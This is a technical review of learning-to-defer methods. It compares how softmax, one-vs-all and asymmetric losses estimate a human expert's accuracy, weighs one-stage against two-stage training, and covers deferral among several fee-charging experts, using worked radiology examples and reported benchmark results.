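Verma and Nalisnick trained a 28-layer network on CIFAR-10 with a simulated expert who was right 75% of the time on five classes and 20% of the time on the other five. The model's estimate of the expert's accuracy exceeded 1 on 39.4% of the 10,000 test images. They rounded those values down to 1 and computed the expected calibration error, which groups cases by their estimate, takes the gap in each group between the estimate and the share the expert got right, and averages the gaps over all cases. The error was 7.58% for the rounded estimate and 3.01% for a model trained with the one-vs-all loss, which has a separate yes-or-no output for the expert that always lies between 0 and 1.

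The rounded estimate's reported calibration error of 7.58% is probably too low. This expert is never right more than 75% of the time on any class, so an estimate of 1 is at least 25 points too high. If 39.4% of the cases have that error, they alone add almost 10 points to the calibration error. The 7.58% and 39.4% figures may come from different runs, though.

A second test varied the expert and the labels. The useful expert was always right on seven classes and guessed on the other three, while the other expert guessed on all ten. The researchers also tried using the raw share *s* as the estimate, because it at least stays between 0 and 1. The table gives the expected calibration errors.

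| Expert | Training labels | One-vs-all | *s*/(1 − *s*) | Raw *s* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | real | 1.68% | 3.32% | 37.15% |
| Useful | random | 2.05% | 2.07% | 39.06% |
| Guessing | real | 0.68% | 3.72% | 2.83% |
| Guessing | random | 0.53% | 0.97% | 0.04% |

The raw share does badly with a useful expert because its correct value is one half when the expert is always right. It is therefore 50 points off on seven classes out of ten, or 35 points overall, which is close to the 37.15% in the first row. That row probably also makes *s*/(1 − *s*) look better than it would with most people. Rounding an estimate above 1 down to 1 gives the right answer for an expert who never errs, but not for one who is right three times in four.

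Verma and Nalisnick also used HAM10000, a collection of 10,015 skin-lesion images in seven categories. A second network simulated the doctor, with access to details such as the patient's age and sex, and was right on 74% of cases. They compared the distribution of predicted error rates with the distribution of true ones using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution must shift to match the other. The distance was 26.72 for the softmax version and 8.02 for one-vs-all. A small distance does not prove that the estimate for each case is right, because two distributions can match even when the individual estimates are wrong.

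Practitioners often recalibrate ordinary classifiers after training. Temperature scaling, for example, divides all the scores by one number fitted on held-out data. Verma and Nalisnick knew of no general way to recalibrate the deferral softmax, because its estimate of the human's accuracy can fall outside the range from 0 to 1 and its scores depend on one another.

### Is the softmax to blame?

Cao and colleagues argue that symmetry causes the problem. A loss is symmetric if it treats all *K* + 1 options alike, so that renumbering them changes nothing else. A general method turns an ordinary classification loss into a deferral loss by applying it once with the true label as the target and, if the expert is right, again with deferral as the target. The cross-entropy surrogate is built this way. Cao and colleagues proved that every symmetric loss used in this method gives an estimate of the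 expert's accuracy with no upper bound, with or without a softmax.

The standard one-vs-all loss for classification is symmetric, and applying it once for the finding and again for deferral makes the model underestimate how likely a finding is. Suppose that in 100 of the X-rays, the first finding is true in 50 and the radiologist is right on 60. The first application gives the first finding's output 50 targets of "yes" and 50 of "no". The second application has deferral as its target on the 60 cases the radiologist gets right, so it adds 60 more targets of "no". The output settles at 50/160, or 0.3125, the same share that the softmax would give. Verma and Nalisnick's loss gives each output only one yes-or-no target per case, so the first finding's output settles at 50/100.

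The theorem also limits any repair to replacing the impossible values, because any bounded estimate for such a loss must agree with the unbounded one wherever the unbounded one is correct at the loss's minimum. Rounding the impossible values to 1 still leaves an overconfident estimate, and choosing a lower value would require already knowing the expert's accuracy.

The remedy of Cao and colleagues is an asymmetric softmax. The label probabilities come from an ordinary softmax over the labels alone. For the expert, the formula leaves out the highest-scoring label, *k*\*:

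$$\psi_\perp=\frac{\exp(g_\perp)}{\exp(g_\perp)+\sum_{k\neq k^*}\exp(g_k)}$$

If the exponentiated scores are 5, 3 and 2 for the findings and 7.5 for deferral, the label probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the estimate of the expert's accuracy is 7.5/(7.5 + 3 + 2) = 0.6.

Leaving out the top label makes the decision agree with the estimates. Let *R* be the sum for the other labels, here 5. The top label's probability is *t*/(*t* + *R*) with *t* = 5, and the expert estimate is the same function with *t* = 7.5. The function increases with *t*, so the expert estimate exceeds the top label's probability exactly when deferral has the highest score. Training uses cross-entropy on the label plus a binary log loss on whether the expert was right. Cao and colleagues proved that this loss is consistent and that its minimum gives both the true label probabilities and the true expert accuracy.

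They tested four losses on CIFAR-100, an image classification task with 100 classes, using an expert who was right 75% of the time on 60 classes and guessed on the other 40. They also used ImageNet-16H, a set of noisy images with answers from real people. They clipped the estimates from the two symmetric losses to between 0 and 1, and averaged the results over five runs.

| Loss | CIFAR-100: system error | Coverage | Calibration error | ImageNet-16H: system error | Coverage | Calibration error |
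|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric softmax | 24.05% | 60.25% | 18.70% | 15.08% | 26.41% | 22.92% |
| Symmetric one-vs-all | 25.29% | 69.08% | 7.47% | 15.15% | 23.08% | 11.68% |
| Asymmetric one-vs-all | 22.81% | 79.76% | 6.10% | 14.17% | 21.56% | 11.57% |
| Asymmetric softmax | 22.48% | 92.63% | 5.58% | 12.59% | 39.48% | 8.13% |

Both asymmetric losses are better calibrated than the symmetric softmax, as the theorem suggests, but on the real human answers symmetric one-vs-all comes very close to its asymmetric version. Ruling out impossible values evidently does not guarantee accurate estimates. The asymmetric losses' advantage also shrinks when the expert knows little. With an expert who was right 75% of the time on only twenty classes, the calibration error was 5.07% for the symmetric softmax and 4.34% for the asymmetric one.

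### Should labels and experts share scores at all?

Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, object to scoring labels and experts as competing options. Label probabilities must add up to one, but an expert's accuracy is a separate number between 0 and 1 that doesn't have to be part of that sum.

Their objection to the asymmetric softmax concerns training. The expert estimate depends on the scores of the runner-up labels, so the expert's mistakes change the classifier. With the scores above, if the first finding is true and the radiologist is wrong, the label loss alone has a gradient of +0.3 on the second finding's score, which would correctly lower that score. The expert term adds −0.36, because raising the runner-up scores is one way to lower the expert estimate. The sum is −0.06, so the training step slightly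 raises the score of a wrong finding. If the radiologist is right, the expert term is +0.24 instead. At an accuracy of 0.6, the expert term averages to zero, so the minimum is still correct, but the term adds noise to the training of the classifier.

The one-vs-all loss has no such leakage, but its label outputs can be inconsistent because they need not add up to one. If two labels get 0.7 and 0.6 and the expert gets 0.65, the system keeps the case. If the label outputs were scaled to add up to one, the top label would get about 0.54 and the system would defer. This conflict disappears with a perfect fit, which real networks do not achieve.

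Montreuil and colleagues instead use a softmax over the labels and an independent yes-or-no output *u* for each expert. With one expert, the loss is

$$-\log p_y-\lambda\big(\mathbb{1}[m=y]\log u+\mathbb{1}[m\neq y]\log(1-u)\big)$$

and the system defers when *u* exceeds the top label probability. The weight λ sets how strongly training emphasises the expert and does not change the minimum. With λ = 1 this is the same function of the probabilities as the asymmetric softmax loss, so for a single expert the dispute is only about how scores become probabilities. If both outputs sit on top of one network, their updates still meet in the shared weights.

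Most of the evidence comes from settings with several experts, where the leakage adds up. On CIFAR-10 with redundant simulated experts, the accuracy of the classifier trained with the asymmetric softmax fell from 83.1% with eight experts to 68.0% with thirty-two, while the separated version stayed at about 91%. The coupling is weakest with one expert, and the main comparisons measure accuracy and regret, not the calibration of the expert estimate. The separated design also resembles the two-network baseline that Mozannar and Sontag's loss beat when training images were scarce. Separate scores could plausibly help with one expert and little data, but this has not yet been shown.

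### What the number is used for

When the expert's workload is limited, it matters how much more accurate the expert is than the classifier, as well as whether the expert is more accurate at all. Suppose a radiologist has time for only one of two batches of a hundred X-rays. On batch A, the classifier is right 80% of the time and the radiologist 95%. On batch B, the classifier is right 70% of the time and the radiologist 75%. Reading A would therefore prevent 15 errors, and reading B would prevent 5. If the system estimates the radiologist's accuracy as 1.22 on both batches and rounds it down to 1, the radiologist's advantage appears to be 20 points on A and 30 on B, so the system assigns the radiologist to B.

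Cao and colleagues capped the share of deferred cases in their CIFAR-100 tests. With an expert who was right 94% of the time on sixty classes and no cap, the system error was 18.69% for the symmetric softmax and 19.30% for the asymmetric softmax, a difference within the noise. When at most 10% of cases could go to the expert, the errors were 59.44% and 22.91%. Without the cap, the symmetric model had deferred about 60% of the pictures. The cap left its classifier to label about half of all the pictures in addition to those it already handled, and it had learned these extra pictures poorly. Poor calibration is therefore only part of the cause of its higher error under the cap.

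Some workplaces set a quota for deferrals instead of a cap. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) tests fixed deferral rates on a picture task with an expert who specialises in dogs. The model alone was right on 67.57% of the pictures. When half of them went to the expert, accuracy fell to 56.87% if they were chosen by the model's confidence, and to 61.23% if they were chosen by an estimate of the difference in error between the model and the expert. If that estimate were reliable, a manager could use it to see in advance that the quota was too high.

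An auditor can check the estimate against the human's record. If it averages 0.85 over 400 deferred X-rays, the radiologist should read about 340 correctly, give or take 14. A count of 300 would be strong evidence that the estimate is faulty or that the radiologist's accuracy has changed. Evaluations that look only at the deferral choices can miss this. For example, the method in *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) learns from delayed human feedback how often a fixed language model is right. The paper evaluates it by deferral regret, the loss compared with the best choices, and not by calibration error. Deferral regret is a sensible measure of the decisions, but it doesn't show how accurate the estimates are.

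The estimate could also help the expert see why a case was passed to them, for instance because the model is 55% sure and the radiologist has been right on 80% of similar images. A rounded estimate of 100% would hide the risk that the radiologist is wrong, and Verma and Nalisnick criticise the softmax version for this reason. They argue that good forecasts can help people to trust a system. It is less clear whether better estimates lead to better human decisions. Nalisnick and colleagues cite one study in which people shown a model's confidence did better when it was skewed, and another in which confidence scores helped whether or not they were calibrated. In both studies, people used the model's answer as advice, which is a different task from taking over a case.

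### Calibrated on which cases?

An estimate can match the expert's accuracy over all cases and still be wrong on the cases the expert receives. Suppose the system estimates that a radiologist has a 0.80 chance of being right on each of 1,000 X-rays, and the radiologist would get 800 right. The expected calibration error is zero. The system defers the 200 X-rays on which the classifier is least sure, with a top probability of 0.70. These are also hard for people, and the radiologist gets only 130 right. The estimate is 15 points too high on the deferred cases, and deferral adds 10 errors because the classifier would have gotten 140 right.

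Random errors in the estimate have a similar effect. Suppose the classifier and the radiologist are both right 75% of the time on every kind of image, and the model estimates the radiologist's accuracy as 70% or 80% with equal probability. The estimate is correct on average, but the system defers only the images with an estimate of 80%, which is 5 points too high. The experiments above measure calibration error over whole test sets, so the error could be larger on the deferred cases even where the reported figure is low.

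The decision to defer depends on two numbers, the expert estimate and the classifier's top probability. If the estimate is correct on average within every combination of the two, it is also correct on average over the deferred set. Nalisnick and colleagues give a related reason to feed the classifier's output into the deferral rule. They prove that with this input, the rule's grouping of cases no longer has to reproduce the classifier's grouping separately. The original system by Madras and colleagues used this input, but most later systems do not.

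An estimate that is correct on average can still be wrong for subgroups. Suppose the system defers 200 X-rays and estimates the radiologist's accuracy on them at 0.80. The radiologist reads 95 of the 100 images with support devices correctly and 65 of the 100 without. That is 160 of 200 overall, which matches the estimate, but the estimate is 15 points too low for images with support devices and 15 points too high for the others. An estimator that is calibrated for several groupings at once is called multi-calibrated, and an auditor can check this only for groupings that have been recorded.

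Each check also needs cases with both an expert answer and a reliable true label. Measuring an accuracy near 0.80 to within 5 points, with 95% confidence, takes about 250 of them. Ten groups need about 2,500, and splitting each group by age band multiplies that by the number of bands. Nalisnick and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their theory, which assumes that people and models are calibrated, although calibration is hard to verify even for modestly fine groupings.

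## Should the predictor and the deferral rule be trained together?

Minimizing a surrogate loss that treats deferral as an extra class trains the classifier and the deferral rule together, which is called **one-stage** or joint training. In **two-stage** or staged training, developers first train a classifier for accuracy on all cases, ignoring the expert, and then fit a deferral rule to the finished classifier. The simplest staged method is confidence comparison, which trains one network on the labels and another on whether the expert is correct, and defers when the second network's confidence is higher.

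If the classifier could be any function, training it first and then the deferral rule would work as well as training them together. The best classifier predicts the most probable label for each *x*, no matter which cases the rule defers. Joint training can therefore help only when the classifier falls short of this ideal, because it is too simple or has too little data.

### A classifier that gives up some cases

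Mozannar and Sontag illustrate this with two groups of cases and a model that can draw only straight boundaries. The expert classifies the larger group perfectly. A complicated curve separates the labels for some of its cases, and others can be told apart only with information that the expert has and the model lacks. In the smaller group, a straight line separates the two labels well. A line fitted to all the cases does not separate the labels in either group. It is better to fit the classifier to the smaller group and use a second line, the deferral rule, to send the larger group to the expert.

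Suppose a radiologist is right on all of a group of 600 X-rays and on 60% of a group of 400. A general classifier is right on 80% of the larger group and 70% of the smaller one, while a specialised classifier is right on 50% and 95%. Ordinary training would select the general classifier, because it makes 240 errors on its own and the specialised one makes 320. But if the radiologist reads the larger group and the classifier reads the smaller one, the system makes 120 errors with the general classifier and 20 with the specialised one.

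Mozannar and Sontag tested a similar setting in 200 trials, each with 1,000 training cases, ten features and randomly drawn groups. With α = 0, their loss beat confidence comparison by an average of 6.39 points of system accuracy (95% interval 3.71 to 9.06) and matched a baseline that was given each case's group. This setting drops the label term whenever the expert is right, so the classifier learns its task only from cases the expert gets wrong. With α = 0.5, or with the consistent setting α = 1, the loss only matched confidence comparison, because the linear model was still trained to fit every label and could not do that and also adapt to the expert. The result is good evidence for specialising a simple classifier, but weak evidence that a consistent joint loss will do so. Realizable-consistent losses, including those of Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024), are better suited to this situation.

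With 2,000 training images from CIFAR-10, the joint loss led by nearly 8 points, which Mozannar and Sontag attribute to the joint method training one network while the baseline trains two. The comparison therefore mixes the benefit of adapting to the expert with the benefit of sharing a network, which a staged method can also do. On CIFAR-100, the lead averaged only 1.6 points for experts who knew between 30 and 90 of the classes. On hate speech, with an expert who was less accurate on tweets in African-American English than on others, the joint loss reached 92.91% and confidence comparison 92.42%, which Mozannar and Sontag treat as similar.

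The hate-speech test also showed that a staged system can be less fair than its parts. The gap in false-alarm rates between tweets in African-American English and other tweets was 0.226 for the classifier alone and 0.03 for an expert who was equally accurate on both groups. When the two were combined by comparing confidence, the gap was 0.449. Joint training would make it easier to constrain the whole system, because the classifier can change as well as the deferral rule. The researchers' joint loss, which had no such constraint, did not reduce the gap significantly.

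The benefit of joint training depended on model size in *Learning to Complement Humans* (2020), which compared it with using a fixed classifier on CAMELYON16, a collection of tissue images used to detect the spread of breast cancer. Joint training improved a one-layer model by up to 20%. For deeper models, it tied with the fixed approach or lowered the loss by around 2%. The gains grew again, to as much as 10%, when some kinds of error were penalized more heavily than others.

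### How large the gap can be

In *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans*, Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues (2022) worked out how much worse staged training can do than joint training on questions with two possible answers. They measure the flexibility of a family of models by its VC dimension, the largest number of points it can label in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane have a VC dimension of 3, because they can produce every labelling of three suitably placed points but cannot do so for any set of four.

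Joint training can help when the predictor cannot classify every case correctly. For example, four equally common kinds of case might lie at the corners of a square, with opposite corners sharing a label. A linear classifier can get any three corners right, but not all four. If the expert is right at only one corner, joint training fits the other three and defers that one, so the system makes no errors. Ordinary training treats the corners alike, so the predictor may misclassify a different corner, where the expert is also wrong. The system then errs on a quarter of all cases.

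Charusaie and colleagues proved that, for any classifier family with VC dimension *d*(H), some combination of data and expert makes the staged system worse than the joint one by at least 1/(*d*(H) + 1). This minimum gap is 25 percentage points for lines in a plane, about 8 for a linear classifier with ten features, and 0.1 for a family with dimension 1,000. They also proved an upper bound on the gap of *d*(R)/*d*(H), where *d*(R) is the dimension of the family of deferral rules. With dimensions of 11 for the rule and 1,000 for the classifier, the upper bound is 1.1 points. It applies to the best-chosen families of those dimensions, so it does not guarantee a small gap for every large model.

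These are worst cases under ideal training. In a CIFAR-10 test, the researchers widened a small network step by step while keeping the deferral rule the same size, and the advantage of joint training shrank, in line with the theory. The expert can still be valuable even with a very large classifier, but the classifier's training may not need to take the expert into account.

### What a specialised classifier gives up

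A classifier that has given up the expert's cases is a poor substitute for the expert. In the example with 1,000 X-rays, the consequences depend on what goes wrong and on whether the hospital refits the deferral rule:

| Situation | Errors with the general classifier | Errors with the specialised classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist performs as recorded | 120 | 20 |
| Radiologist is right on only 70% of the larger group, rule unchanged | 300 | 200 |
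| Radiologist is right on only 50% of the larger group, rule refitted | 240 | 320 |
| No radiologist available | 240 | 320 |

If the rule keeps sending the same cases, a weaker radiologist adds the same number of errors to both systems, so the specialised classifier still makes 100 fewer. The general classifier does better only if the hospital can take cases back from the radiologist and the radiologist's accuracy on the larger group falls below about 63%. The radiologist's absence is a more serious risk, because the specialised classifier must then answer cases it never learned. Cao and colleagues found the same weakness in a jointly trained model when they capped deferrals in their tests.

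A specialised classifier is also trained to suit one expert. A hospital group with twenty radiologists would need twenty classifiers, or one trained for a typical radiologist who may not resemble any of them.

### Underfitting when the expert's time has a price

Joint losses have another weakness when consulting the expert carries a fixed cost *c*₀ in addition to the cost of the expert's errors. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, in *Post-hoc Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2022), traced this to the weights in the cross-entropy surrogate. Each option's weight is the highest cost among the options minus its own cost. When the expert is wrong, deferral has the highest cost, 1 + *c*₀. The true label costs 0, so its weight is 1 + *c*₀. Each wrong label costs 1, so its weight is *c*₀, which would be 0 without the fixed cost. Training therefore rewards the classifier for giving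 some probability to every wrong label.

Machine-learning researchers know this effect as label smoothing, and in small doses they use it on purpose. Here the dose grows with the number of labels *K*. Suppose the image settles the label completely and the expert is always wrong. The minimum gives the true label a share of (1 + *c*₀)/(1 + *Kc*₀) and each wrong label *c*₀/(1 + *Kc*₀). With *c*₀ = 0.1 the shares are:

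| Number of labels | Share of the true label | Share of each wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.846 | 0.077 |
| 10 | 0.550 | 0.050 |
| 100 | 0.100 | 0.009 |

The true label still ranks first, so the loss remains consistent. But with 100 labels the gap between right and wrong labels is only 0.09, and a network trained on limited data can easily rank a wrong label above the right one. Narasimhan and colleagues trained a small network on CIFAR-100, with a larger network as the expert. As they raised *c*₀ from 0 towards 1, the small network underfit, and its accuracy fell even on its training images. The one-vs-all loss had a similar problem when they extended it to include a charge.

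In Mozannar and Sontag's original loss, the smoothing affects only cases that the expert gets wrong. On cases the expert gets right, a wrong label is the most heavily penalized option, so wrong labels keep a weight of 0. The smoothing is still a problem, because a good classifier matters most on the cases the expert gets wrong.

Narasimhan and colleagues offer two remedies, both of which keep the charge for deferring, *c*₀, out of the classifier's training. The first, threshold correction, trains one network with *c*₀ = 0, using an ordinary softmax for the labels and a separate yes-or-no output for the expert. The system then defers when the classifier's estimated error is at least the expert's estimated error plus *c*₀. If the classifier's top probability is 0.70 and the expert's estimated accuracy is 0.85, the system compares 0.30 with 0.15 + *c*₀. It defers at a charge of 0.10 and keeps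 the case at 0.20, and changing the charge requires no retraining.

The second remedy also trains the classifier with *c*₀ = 0, but then freezes its label scores and trains only the deferral score *r*, with the loss

$$\mathbb{1}[h(x)\neq y]\;\phi(r)+\big(\mathbb{1}[m\neq y]+c_0\big)\,\phi(-r)$$

where φ is the logistic loss and a positive *r* means deferral. The classifier's mistakes push *r* up, and the expert's mistakes and the charge push it down. At the minimum, the sigmoid of *r* equals the classifier's error divided by the sum of that error and the expert's total cost. In the same example this is 0.30/0.55, or 0.55, at a charge of 0.10, and 0.30/0.65, or 0.46, at a charge of 0.20. The system defers above one half, so the decisions agree with threshold correction.

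On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, where the expert was a network trained on only some of the classes, both remedies beat the older joint losses at most deferral rates, with the largest gains when few cases went to the expert. When the penalty for deferring was high, the joint losses did worse than an ordinary classifier that never deferred. Threshold correction did slightly better than the second remedy on these image tasks, but worse on synthetic two-group data, where a linear model could not estimate the label probabilities well. Threshold correction's guarantee depends on those estimates. With *c*₀ = 0.1, if the label probabilities are off by a total of 0.04 per case and the expert's error rate by 0.03, the bound allows a loss about 10 points above the best possible.

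Liu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Underfitting in Learning to Defer with Consistent Losses*, kept one-stage training and changed the loss. According to *When More Experts Hurt* (2026), their method uses intermediate results of the learning process to remove the smoothing term. They report that the new loss is still consistent and improves on existing methods. Underfitting is therefore a defect of particular losses, and charging for the expert's time does not by itself rule out joint training. With several experts, underfitting can appear even without a charge.

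### Fitting a rule to a finished model

Developers often already have a classifier, and retraining it may be out of the question. Mao, Mohri and colleagues, in *Two-Stage Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (2023), point out that retraining a large language model together with a deferral rule could take weeks or months. Their method leaves the classifier alone. With one expert and no charge, it works as follows:

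1. Train a classifier with ordinary cross-entropy, or take one that exists, and freeze it.
2. Collect cases with a true label and an expert answer, and record whether the classifier was right and whether the expert was right.
3. Add one learned score *s*₁ for deferral, next to the classifier's highest label score *s*₀. The deferral share is *q* = exp(*s*₁)/(exp(*s*₀) + exp(*s*₁)).
4. Minimise the loss −𝟙[*h*(*x*) = *y*] log(1 − *q*) − 𝟙[*m* = *y*] log *q*, changing only the deferral score.
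5. Defer when *s*₁ is larger than *s*₀.

If the classifier's accuracy on some kind of case is *p* and the expert's is *a*, the minimum is at *q* = *a*/(*p* + *a*). With *p* = 0.70 and *a* = 0.85, *q* is 0.55, so the system defers. Step 2 should use cases that the classifier did not train on, because the rule would otherwise learn from memorised answers to keep nearly every case, as happened with the mixture-of-experts loss.

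*Learning to Defer for Causal Discovery with Imperfect Experts* (2025) proves that learning when to defer reduces to ordinary yes-or-no classification on the cases where exactly one of the classifier and the expert is right. When both are right or both are wrong, the choice between them does not affect the error count. Suppose that out of 1,000 X-rays, both are right on 700, both are wrong on 50, only the classifier is right on 100, and only the radiologist is right on 150. The hospital has paid for 1,000 readings, but only 250 of them help to decide who should answer.

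Mao and colleagues proved that their two-stage loss is consistent. For one expert with no charge for deferring, if the first-stage loss is within *u*₁ of its minimum and the second-stage loss within *u*₂, the system error exceeds the best possible by at most √(2*u*₁) + 2√(2*u*₂). This form of the bound assumes that the model families are rich enough to contain the ideal solution, which they are not in the two-group example. They also proved realizable consistency, but only for a constant deferral cost that does not depend on whether the expert is right, so that result does not cover a fallible radiologist.

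In their experiments, a small network deferred to a single larger one. This raised accuracy over the small network alone from 70.56% to 72.63% on CIFAR-10 and from 91.12% to 91.85% on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. The researchers knew of no established baselines for this setting and made no other comparison, so the experiments do not show that training in two stages works better than training in one. They also argue that the remedies of Narasimhan and colleagues do not apply to a classifier pretrained in the ordinary way. This claim is too strong for the second remedy, because its loss needs only the classifier's answers, and Narasimhan and colleagues prove that this loss gives the right deferral rule for any fixed classifier.

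*Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* also starts from a fixed classifier, but gives every training case two weights, one computed as exp(−loss/γ) from the classifier's loss and the other by the same formula from the expert's loss. The constant γ sets how sharply a weight falls as the loss grows. If an error counts as a loss of 1 and γ is 0.5, a right answer has weight 1 and a wrong one 0.135. A small model then learns to predict the classifier's share of the combined weight on each case. For *p* = 0.70 and *a* = 0.85, the average weights are 0.74 and 0.87, so the classifier's share is 0.46. The system defers the cases with the lowest shares, and a manager can change the deferral rate by moving the cut-off, without retraining.

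Moving the cut-off is convenient but not always optimal. As γ approaches zero, the share becomes *p*/(*p* + *a*), which depends on the ratio of the two accuracies, while the number of errors that deferral prevents depends on their difference. In a task with many labels, the classifier might be right on 20% of one kind of case and the expert on 40%, while on another kind the classifier is right on 60% and the expert on 85%. Ranking by share sends the first kind to the expert first, which prevents 20 errors per hundred cases, although deferring the second kind would prevent 25. The deferral share of Mao and colleagues has the same problem. The consistency results for the density-ratio losses also match each cut-off to one particular charge.

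The experiments used images, some of them medical, with neural networks as the experts. On clean data, all the methods performed about equally well. When the researchers corrupted the labels, made some classes rare or used a specialist expert, the density-ratio losses were usually best or second best. The two-stage loss of Mao and colleagues and plain confidence both failed badly on skin images with a specialist expert. A simple regression on who was right did best in two settings and failed in another, possibly because it overfit.

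*When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) covers a case where the second stage adds nothing, because the second model's errors are hard to predict from the first model's outputs. A learned rule then does no better than assuming a constant error rate, which amounts to deferring whenever the first model is unsure. If a radiologist's mistakes come from fatigue and interruptions, the image may contain nothing that helps the rule predict them.

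### Choosing between them

The answer also depends on which data are scarce. If a hospital has 100,000 labelled X-rays and its radiologist has read 2,000 of them, staged training can use all 100,000 for the classifier, but a joint loss can use only the 2,000 because it needs the radiologist's answer on every case. In the CIFAR-10 tests of Charusaie and colleagues, staged training did better when most images lacked an expert answer. Pretraining the joint model's classifier on the images without expert answers narrowed the gap but did not close it when expert answers were few. The joint loss did better in Mozannar and Sontag's test with 2,000 images because every image had an expert answer, so staging gave the classifier no extra data.

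Joint training therefore makes most sense for a small model that works with one steady expert who has answered most of the training cases. Two-stage training makes more sense when the model is large and pretrained, the staff changes or human answers are scarce. A developer can also combine the two by retraining only the last layer of a large network with a joint loss, although the limits on linear models apply again. In 2021, Okati and colleagues proposed another compromise that alternates between training the classifier on cases where its loss is below the human's and refitting the deferral rule. Charusaie and colleagues report that this method matches Mozannar and Sontag's loss in practice.

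A developer with a finished classifier can check with little work whether joint training is worthwhile. The developer fits a deferral rule, retrains a copy of the classifier on only the cases the rule keeps, and compares the two classifiers on new cases that the rule keeps. In the two-group example, accuracy on these cases would rise from 70% to 95%. If accuracy barely changes, specialisation offers little benefit, and the general classifier is the safer choice because it can better handle the other cases when the radiologist is away.

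## How does the system choose among several experts?

A hospital with several radiologists has to decide whether to defer an image and, if so, who reads it. With *J* experts, the deferral rule returns 0 if the system keeps the case, or the number, from 1 to *J*, of the expert who receives it. Expert *j* has an accuracy *a*_j(*x*) that varies from case to case and may charge a fee β_j per reading, measured in errors. A fee of 0.05 means that the hospital treats the fees for twenty readings as equivalent to one error.

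As with one expert, the rule takes the cheapest option at each *x*. Expert *j*'s expected cost is 1 − *a*_j(*x*) + β_j, so the best rule is

$$r^*(x)=\begin{cases}0&\text{if }\max_y\eta_y(x)\ \ge\ \max_j\,(a_j(x)-\beta_j)\\ \arg\max_j\,(a_j(x)-\beta_j)&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Suppose a hospital employs a heart specialist, who charges 0.05 per reading, and a lung specialist, who charges 0.15. The table gives each one's accuracy on four kinds of X-ray.

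| Kind of image | Classifier | Heart specialist | Lung specialist | Best choice without fees | Best choice with fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible enlarged heart | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.82 | heart specialist | heart specialist |
| Faint spot on a lung | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.90 | lung specialist | lung specialist |
| Routine check | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.96 | lung specialist | classifier |
| Fluid around the lungs | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.85 | lung specialist | heart specialist |

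The lung specialist is the more accurate of the two on average. That specialist would make 47 errors reading a hundred images of each kind, while the rule that ignores fees makes 36. Adding its 50 in fees brings that rule's total to 86. The rule that accounts for fees makes 42 errors and pays 25 in fees, for a total of 67.

### Training with several experts

The first consistent losses for this problem came from Verma, Barrejón and Nalisnick (2022), in *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts*. They also proved that an earlier mixture-of-experts loss for teams is inconsistent. Their training data contain every expert's answer to every case. The model has *K* label scores and *J* deferral scores, one for each expert, and a softmax turns all of them into shares. The loss adds one term for each expert who was right:

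$$L_{SM}=-\log p_y-\sum_{j=1}^{J}\mathbb{1}[m_j=y]\,\log p_{\perp j}$$

At the minimum, every share has the same divisor, 1 + Σ_j *a*_j. For example, suppose a group of X-rays has three possible findings, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and two radiologists are right on 60% and 90% of these X-rays. The divisor is 2.5, so the findings get shares of 0.20, 0.12 and 0.08, and the radiologists get 0.24 and 0.36. The system correctly sends the image to the better radiologist, who has the largest share.

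An expert's estimated accuracy is that expert's share divided by the total share of the labels, so 0.24/0.40 gives 0.6 and 0.36/0.40 gives 0.9. As with one expert, the estimate has no upper limit, but now an error in one expert's share also distorts the estimates for the others. If the network gives the better radiologist 0.44 instead of 0.36 and the labels' total falls to 0.32, that radiologist's estimate becomes 1.375. The other radiologist's estimate rises from 0.6 to 0.75, even though that radiologist's share hasn't changed.

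The one-vs-all loss avoids this by giving each expert a separate yes-or-no output. With the logistic loss φ, it is

$$L_{OvA}=\phi(g_y)+\sum_{y'\neq y}\phi(-g_{y'})+\sum_{j=1}^{J}\Big(\mathbb{1}[m_j=y]\,\phi(g_{\perp j})+\mathbb{1}[m_j\neq y]\,\phi(-g_{\perp j})\Big)$$

The sigmoid of *g*_⊥j estimates expert *j*'s accuracy directly.

Verma and colleagues tested both losses on CIFAR-10 with copies of one simulated expert, who was right 70% of the time on five classes and guessed on the rest. As the pool grew from 4 to 20 experts, the expected calibration error stayed near 2% for one-vs-all and was about 4.5% for the softmax. In another test, one of four experts always guessed while the other three improved from 20% to 95% accuracy on five classes. The softmax's calibration error for the guessing expert rose almost in step with the others' accuracy, while the one-vs-all estimate stayed accurate.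 A hospital using the softmax version could therefore overrate its weakest reader if the other readers are skilled.

Better calibration didn't always lead to better decisions. In the test with copies, one-vs-all gave higher system accuracy in the smaller pools, but the softmax was more accurate with twenty experts. On skin lesions and galaxy pictures, with two to ten simulated experts of increasing ability, the softmax system sometimes did worse than a classifier working alone, while one-vs-all never did.

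### A general recipe, with fees

*Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* derives a whole family of losses by rewriting the system loss. Let *c*_j be the cost of deferring to expert *j* on a training case. A system that defers hasn't named the true label, so the indicator 𝟙[choice ≠ *y*] equals 1 whenever it defers. The system loss therefore equals

$$\mathbb{1}[\text{choice}\neq y]+\sum_{j=1}^{J}(1-c_j)\,\mathbb{1}[\text{choice}\neq\perp_j]-\sum_{j=1}^{J}(1-c_j)$$

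The last sum doesn't depend on the model, so training can ignore it. What remains is a weighted sum of ordinary classification errors over *K* + *J* options, and any suitable classification loss ℓ can replace them:

$$L=\ell(y)+\sum_{j=1}^{J}(1-c_j)\,\ell(\perp_j)$$

If ℓ is cross-entropy and *c*_j is 1 for a wrong expert and 0 for a right one, this is the softmax loss above. A fee changes the weights, so an expert who is right and charges 0.1 gets weight 0.9 rather than 1.

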